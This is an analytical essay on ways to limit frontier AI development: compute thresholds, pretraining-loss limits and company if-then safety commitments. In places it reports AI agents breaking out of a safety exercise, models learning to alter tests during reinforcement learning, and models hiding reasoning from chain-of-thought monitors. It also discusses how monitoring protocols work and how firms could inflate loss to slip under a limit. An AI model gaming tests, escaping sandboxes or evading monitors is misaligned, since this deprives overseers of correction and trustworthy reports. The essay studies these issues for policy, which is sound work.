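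thezvi expects very strong pressure to hand control to AI once superintelligence exists, and thinks that all the known alternatives look even worse. On this view, people who have no good plan for an aligned superintelligence shouldn't be trying to build one at all.

Altman and Brockman would raise their limit as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases, and as human capabilities grow. Better alignment wouldn't help the minister, though, because her AI is already aligned. She would have to understand more herself, or the AI would have to explain its budgets in terms she could check. Solomonoff hoped intelligent machines would explain new technology in this way. Of these conditions for raising the limit, only the growth of human capabilities directly addresses the problem that is supposed to remain after alignment.

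### Smarter than which people?

A limit relative to people requires a scale on which both people and AI have a place. Chess has one. Under the Elo system, players gain and lose rating points according to their results, and the gap d between two ratings predicts the share of the points that the weaker player will win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A chess player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score about 24 per cent. The expected score falls to 1 per cent with a gap of 800 points and 0.1 per cent with a gap of 1,200. A regulator could therefore set a clear limit by allowing chess programs to be up to 200 points stronger than the best human.

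Even in chess, the rating scale measures large gaps poorly. In a thousand games against a program 1,200 points stronger, a person could expect to score about one point, the equivalent of a single win. It would take many thousands of games to tell that program from one 1,400 points stronger than the person. Most other work has no such scale, because no match with agreed rules can settle whose economic policy or research programme was better. Perplexity, the metric OpenAI favours, measures how well a model predicts text, which doesn't show how far the model is ahead of people at anything else.

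A limit set relative to human ability must also specify which people to compare against. They might be average adults, the best expert in each field or the staff of a whole institution, with or without AI help. Suppose the limit is 1.5 times the ability of a person using the best approved model, and that such a person performs as well as the model does. The first model may then reach 1.5 times the original human level. That raises the baseline, so the second may reach 2.25 times that level and the tenth about 58 times. Such a limit restricts only the size of each step. If the limit is based on unaided people instead, growth in their abilities would hardly raise it, because they improve so slowly.

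According to NDTV Profit, Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, and said society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

### Recognising a banned system before it exists

The table sets out the five parts of each proposal. The Sanders–Casar bill has two rows because its ban and its pause are separate rules.

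| Proposal | Quantity measured | Limit | Required action | Condition for resuming | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | "Power", undefined | GPT-4 | Stop training | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to act |
| 2025 Statement | Performance on cognitive tasks | Better than all humans at most, or essentially all | Don't develop | Scientific consensus and public support | Unspecified |
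| Sanders–Casar ban | Cognitive performance, power over humanity, precursor traits | Better than humans in most domains, able to disempower humanity, or any one trait | Don't develop or deploy | None | New federal department |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training compute | 10^25 operations | Pause development | Department staffed and rules set | New federal department |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Computing power | Low enough to stop progress now | Stop building more capable AI | No date or test | Parties to a treaty |
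| OpenAI | Ability relative to people | Unspecified | Stop at each threshold | Adequate safeguards, with monitorability first | "Society" sets the limit; no enforcer named |

The Sanders–Casar pause is the only proposal for which every column lists something an inspector could check. However, its condition for resuming development concerns the regulator, and the permanent ban proposed alongside it relies on abilities that are much harder to define.

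Inspectors can test a model's abilities only once it is at least partly trained. A ban on development has to work earlier, while a company is still choosing its data, methods and computing power, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from those choices. Pachocki concedes this even for perplexity, his preferred measure. A company could begin a training run expecting an ordinary model and discover at the end that it had built an illegal one.

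The bill's second definition is even harder to apply. Inspectors could ask a model to plan the disempowerment of humanity and study the plan, but they couldn't safely test whether it would work. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. By then a company would already have built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people would be unable to destroy it.

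OpenAI's thresholds have a similar weakness if companies measure only finished models. A company that found its model had overshot a threshold could withhold it from customers, but would still have it. To refuse permission before training starts, a regulator has to rely on what is known by then, such as the planned computing power and the previous model's abilities. The Sanders–Casar bill uses both, through its compute threshold and its list of precursor traits. That makes it the most workable of these proposals before training, when a ban matters most, but it is also why the bill would cover so much of the AI people already use.

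## Can the line be set by computing power or prediction error?

Regulators who want to refuse permission before a model exists need a measure they can know in advance. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because a company must decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before it starts training. Chips and energy are also scarce, so governments can find out who is buying them, and for several years the amount of computing roughly predicted how capable a model would be, as Caputo explains. Prediction error, the measure Pachocki favours, becomes known only during training, but it more closely reflects what the model can do.

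### How many operations a training run takes

Engineers estimate the computing power for pretraining with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change that parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. A machine that performed a billion billion operations per second would take about seven months.

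An inspector could also estimate the computation used in training from the number of chips and how long they ran. According to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, they performed about 2 × 10^25 operations.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A company has to add the computing used for reinforcement learning separately. Training compute also excludes the computing a finished model uses to answer questions. A model that writes 30 times as much reasoning before each answer needs roughly 30 times as much computing to run, and often gives better answers, but its training compute stays the same.

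### Legal thresholds that impose duties

The example model would be above the threshold of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

A company whose model crosses the European line must notify the European Commission, test the model for large-scale risks and reduce them, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The company may argue that its model poses no such risks despite its size, and the Commission may impose the same duties on a smaller model. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, but crossing the line doesn't trigger such an order.

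In California, a company that crosses the line must report critical safety incidents to the state and, when it releases a new model, publish basic information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, publish a safety plan and follow it. Neither law requires anyone to stop training.

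A rough measure is easier to accept for duties like these than for a halt. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban at the same threshold would destroy all the model's value. Under either kind of rule, a dangerous model that falls below the threshold can do harm. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

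### The draft treaty's far lower caps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would halt development by limiting the computing power used in training. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only under supervision. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10^23 operations.

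The treaty's main cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 operations. The treaty would permit only about three times as many.

The caps are so low partly because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and the institute wants a wide margin. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a cap that is safe today may not be in a few years. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

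Lower caps are harder to enforce because inspectors would have to track much smaller groups of chips. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could perform 10^26 operations in three months, while 320 could perform 10^24 in the same time.

### How better methods erode a fixed cap

If the computing needed for a given ability halves every h months, then t months after lawmakers set a cap, a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken 2^(t/h) times as much computing when the cap was set. Forethought used an estimate of h = 8 months for language models, with a range of 5 to 14. The table shows how much looser a fixed cap would become at each of these rates.

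| Halving time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 times | 28 times | 147 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |

At the middle rate, after 33 months a company could train the equivalent of the example model, which took 1.8 × 10^25 operations, without exceeding the treaty's cap of 10^24. The treaty therefore depends on its restrictions on research as much as on its caps.

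Lawmakers could instead lower the cap on a schedule. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, they would have to cut the cap by about 65 per cent a year at the middle rate and by 81 per cent at the fastest. They can't know the future rate, and it may rise as AI takes over more of the research. But some of the past gains may work only in large models. If so, a low cap would lose its effect more slowly than in the table.

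Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. The models below that line already include some of the most capable in existence. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" still allows for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

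A ban at 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations for one training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI development. But companies also use it for experiments and for generating training data, so the size of one run is becoming a worse measure of the effort behind it.

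The European rules count the computing used to generate training data as part of training. Neither they nor the Californian law counts the experiments researchers run to find a better method, though these experiments allow the next run to use less computing.

Since June, Anthropic has suggested lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. A lower threshold would bring more models under the existing duties for a while, but it would erode in the same way.

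The disclosure also weakens a common assumption about international agreements, that governments could monitor every group of chips large enough to train a leading model. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better methods because governments would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If a leading model needs less than 10^26 operations, governments would have to monitor many more groups of chips.

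A model trained with less computing power can be more capable than one trained with more. Each new GPT model had taken roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations. Transformer reports that Epoch AI estimated GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was more capable. A cap set between the two amounts would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.

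### What pretraining loss measures

To calculate pretraining loss, researchers take text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a loss of zero. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their errors would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, for an average loss of 1.03. Confident mistakes raise the loss the most, because −ln(p) grows without limit as p approaches zero.

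Perplexity restates the loss as a number of choices. It equals e^loss, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2. On average, the model's predictions are then as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

In the essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki gave the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on part of its own code. The table converts his figures, assuming, as is usual, that they are natural logarithms. The two figures with three decimal places come from 机器之心's account of his data.

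| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new surprises | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

The differences look small because much of any text is easy to predict. Almost any model can predict that a bracket will close or that "States" will follow "United" in a news report. Later gains must come from tokens that are harder to predict. For example, to predict the last line of a long calculation, a model more or less has to do the calculation.

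### Pachocki's case for a limit based on loss

GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing before it answered. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics near a loss of 0.76. Pachocki says they answered question after question that he and his colleagues had thought about for years. He thinks models could make a similar breakthrough in AI research as early as 2027 by finding much better pretraining methods, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably couldn't keep up.

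He therefore wants AI companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't propose either figure as the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he gives no date either.

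A loss limit avoids the main problem with a cap on computing power. If researchers find a method that achieves the same loss with half the computing power, developers can use it to reach a lower loss without exceeding the cap, but a loss limit would still stop them at the same loss. thezvi quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, though he isn't sure it is the right measure.

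Engineers can also track loss during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, and could stop a run as it approached the limit. A company that planned badly would then have an unfinished model rather than a finished, illegal one. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

There may be little time to agree on a value. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI almost a year and a half at the old rate, but would take about two and a half months at the new one.

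It is less clear that the fall in loss caused the new abilities. thezvi points out that almost everything about the models has been improving over time, including loss and mathematical skill, so the two would move together in any case. OpenAI also changed the later stages of its training over the same period. Even if loss does drive ability, it is hard to predict what will happen at 0.70 from one observation at 0.76.

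### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

Pachocki acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare, that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, that it excludes progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

Some text is unpredictable even in principle, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so the loss can't reach zero. How much a given fall in loss matters depends on the lowest value possible. If that value is 0.60 on OpenAI's data, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the avoidable error, compared with only 13 per cent if the lowest value is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would therefore permit increasingly large gains in ability at the stage when he most wants to slow down.

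Prediction error, or loss, isn't tied to real tasks, so it is hard to choose a limit for any particular danger. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could say what a model must not be able to do, but not what loss corresponds to that ability. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low loss doesn't prove accuracy. A model that predicts text well will also predict the mistakes people commonly make.

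Comparing models from different companies is difficult because each company tests on different text and splits that text into tokens differently. For example, two equally good models might each have a total error of 200 on the same passage. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model has a loss, or average error per token, of 0.8 and the second has a loss of 1.0. A rule against models with a loss below 0.9 would bar the first and allow the second.

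Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the error by the number of bytes, which would give both models in this example the same score. thezvi reports that Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is valid because the two companies also split text into tokens the same way.

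Anthropic's published losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's losses were 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. A direct comparison would put Claude 1 far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

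Each company could instead accept a limit relative to its own present loss, such as a fall of no more than 5 per cent. The loss of Anthropic's unreleased model is already about 5 per cent below that of Fable 5.2, and the loss of OpenAI's is about 4 per cent below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody can tell which is the greater improvement without knowing the lowest possible loss on each company's data.

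A common test would solve most of this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think a competent third party could put one together quite easily.

### What a limit of 0.89 would have done

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and explained why he didn't want to base a limit on loss alone. His strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's older models, whose losses he compared with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column of the table shows which models would be forbidden under a hypothetical ban on losses below 0.89.

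| Model | Loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Barred |

The limit would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. No other limit would have done better, because any limit strict enough to bar o3 would also have barred GPT-4.5, and the loosest such limit would have separated o3 from GPT-4o by only 0.002.

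Reinforcement learning explains the pattern. OpenAI used it to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, which greatly improved their results but hardly affected how well the underlying models predicted text. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to about 140.

The gap also appears in the other direction. According to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026, but its capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much. So a regulator couldn't correct for reinforcement learning by adding a fixed allowance.

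Pachocki could answer that a limit on loss is meant to restrict potential, and that GPT-4.5 was the right model to bar because a model built on it might well have beaten o3 with the same reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable defence of the order in which the limit would catch models, but it doesn't address the models the limit would let through. Faisal quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". To be safe, people need an upper bound, which would give some assurance that a permitted model can't do much harm.

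### Making a model look worse than it is

Companies normally want their models' loss to be as low as possible. Under a limit, they would have a reason to make it look higher, and they could do so without harming the product.

Because of how loss is defined, a model can be extremely capable and still have a high loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single such token in the test would make its loss infinite.

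An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a milder version might be enough. If a company trained a model to give one token in every hundred a thousandth of the probability it would otherwise get, the loss would rise by 0.01 × ln(1,000), or about 0.07. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would then rise from 0.761 to about 0.83, making it look weaker than Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, although it would be nearly as useful as before.

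According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists changes that a company could make for ordinary technical reasons. Engineers usually shrink the adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, but they could do this differently. They could also train the model on another goal alongside predicting the next token, choose a type of model that doesn't predict tokens one after another, or not match the format of the test text to that of the training text.

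None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Kaplan contrasts pretraining loss with a score for finished models, such as the capability index. To lower that score, a company would have to make its product worse or deliberately misreport the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie than a questionable technical choice.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors could deal with the obvious cases by reading the training programs and data. They could also give the model extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. The harder problem is deciding what counts as cheating. A company that switched to predicting several tokens at once might be evading the limit, or might have found a better way to train.

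### The push towards reinforcement learning

If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to give smaller, cheaper pretrained models much more of this training, or even to move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. He thinks this could make AI less safe.

His reason is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grading program scores highly, even when the program is faulty. For instance, if a coding task gives full marks whenever a set of tests passes, a model may learn to alter the tests. Anthropic uses thousands of such practice tasks and has linked some recent misconduct by its models to faulty tasks. More intensive training makes a model pursue a high score more strongly.

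Predicting text doesn't reward cheating in a comparable way, and Kaplan thinks that stronger pretrained models learn more general lessons from training meant to make them behave well. He cites four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. On an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores improved with the size and strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

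Four models from one company can't establish a rule, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising when it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

Pachocki worries most that more capable pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that models can complete more tasks without any written reasoning as loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan concedes that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to.

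He replies that the models used as monitors can improve at the same rate. Better monitors would help catch visible misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment, but they would do less against a plan the monitored model never wrote down, because even a very capable monitor can only read what was written. Kaplan's argument is therefore a good reason to restrict reinforcement learning as well, but a weaker reason to leave pretraining unrestricted.

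Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would add a capability score for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside inspectors with nearly the same access as employees, called embedded evaluators, would check the figures for unreleased models. He also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research. He gives no threshold on any of these measures at which development should stop.

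### Would a loss limit still be worth having?

Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies do not train any model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI down.

The main drawback they see is that unused methods would pile up, because researchers could keep finding better ways to pretrain models during the limit without being allowed to use them on a large scale. If the computing needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, companies would end a one-year limit with methods nearly three times as efficient as when it began. Once the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump most of the way back to where it would have been. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed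 Limit*, notes that Anthropic raised the same concern.

Larsen and colleagues don't think this objection is decisive. Companies would still gain time for safety work, and the accumulated unused methods would make matters worse overall only if the faster progress afterwards did more harm than the delay did good. A regulator could also loosen the limit in small steps. They would be much more enthusiastic about a version that also restricted research on pretraining methods, roughly as the draft treaty does.

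Larsen and colleagues are less troubled than Pachocki by the unknown floor and the lack of a link to real tasks. Both problems make it hard to decide when a limit should begin, but Larsen and colleagues already believe that companies should slow down now, so for them the present loss is as good a value as any. Someone who would rather wait until models reached a particular level of danger would find it harder to choose a value.

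They also note that Pachocki does not say who would decide whether a company has kept to the limit. A reasonable third party would have to do this. They expect the first version of the standard to have faults and hope that companies would improve it after agreeing to it, for example by adding limits on later training.

Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. They think that model could then most likely build still smarter systems without crossing the limit on loss. If so, a company could start the process that Pachocki wants to prevent without lowering its loss at all. Tests of what the finished model can do may therefore be essential, because nothing else would give any warning.

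## Can the line be set by dangerous abilities?

The leading AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities and have published what they will do if they find one. Anthropic (2026) calls such promises if-then commitments. For example, if a model can seriously help someone make a biological weapon, then the company will withhold the model until it can block that use. The company makes the promise before it knows which model will have the ability, when it has no finished product to protect.

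Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and other companies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development. In May 2025, Anthropic's testers found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. It was the first model to trigger the company's stronger protections, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic put these protections in place, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and released the model.

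### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in August 2026 shows what happens when a model approaches a much higher threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each ability it covers. A model reaches the High level if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

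A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a level. Testers use the best tools available and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would get round refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more thorough tests by experts. The group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

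OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It moved Astra's work into more isolated computer systems and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish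 within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Because of Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. But it did not stop development entirely, as some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI had found only that Astra "may" be Critical. For a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards rather than a halt, and OpenAI's response is consistent with that requirement. However, it wrote the new safeguards after the finding, although an if-then commitment is meant to ensure they are ready beforehand. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

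### The three policies side by side

The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (published April 2026).

| Company | Abilities covered | What triggers a halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Crossing the automated research threshold without adequate safeguards, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals have strong safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and an oversight trust |
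| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Reaching the Critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; evading oversight | No explicit halt, but further development requires adequate security | An unnamed "governance function" |

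OpenAI has the clearest instruction to halt, but it never defines how sure it must be that its safeguards work. For that reason, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the instruction "isn't much of a commitment".

If a model could help with a biological weapon, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before outsiders can use it. The company may keep developing the model if it is protected against theft. That makes sense for weapons, since terrorists would need access to the model to misuse it. A model that automates AI research could do harm inside the company, so Google DeepMind also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement.

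All three companies also leave room to respond to their rivals. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models are already public with few protections. One careless release could therefore lead several companies to weaken their safeguards.

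### How Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to deploying or even storing a model only if the model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds or the matching safeguards were in place. This commitment held whatever Anthropic's rivals did, but version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise.

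Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It also recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but won't promise to adopt them if other developers don't.

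Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a rival with poor or unknown safeguards is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic could still pause in that situation, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

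The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. He described it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattack. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result.

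The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic will keep its promises, because a promise matters most when a company would rather not keep it. Anthropic had also withdrawn a commitment before. In 2023, it said it would define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete, when Anthropic released Opus 4 at the third level, it had set out the abilities that would require the fourth but not the detailed warning signs it had promised.

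Anthropic is right that a pause by one company may do little good if the others carry on. But a promise to stop only when rivals are behind or equally careful puts little pressure on them, and if every company made the same promise, each could wait for the others.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The automated research threshold matters most for the singularity, because it is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. There are two ways to meet it. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

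- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in its models' overall abilities at double the earlier rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
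- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally made training nine times as effective in a year, reaching the threshold would require making it about 81 times as effective. Doubling researchers' productivity is easier, since twice the effort doesn't usually bring twice the progress.

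Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. It clarified the wording in April 2026 and revised it in July to deal with a case in which AI speeds up research but overall progress doesn't accelerate. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but AI restored it to that pace. AI would have doubled the speed of research, but the threshold would not be met, because there would be no sign of runaway progress ahead.

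In its August risk report, Anthropic found an acceleration of less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

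No existing measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, a difference of 1.5 per cent. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read Anthropic's policy and METR's later report of a rough doubling, and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic came to a similar conclusion within days, in documents it filed with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. On 2 November, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it concluded in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it said in a second filing that the company had met it, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models rather than by what current ones had done. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma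 privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the change between the two filings.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Counting expectations is also sensible, because test scores show how fast research was going when a company built the models, so a rule based on them would react late. But the public can't check the forecasts, because the filing doesn't name the future models or give a date, and Anthropic had its forecasts removed from METR's public report.

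Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, it will attempt ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models' alignment systematically. It must also publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had planned to take such steps by this point. In the 10 November filing, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. The promises to delay development apply only to a company that has a clear lead or careful rivals.

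### When a model passes every test

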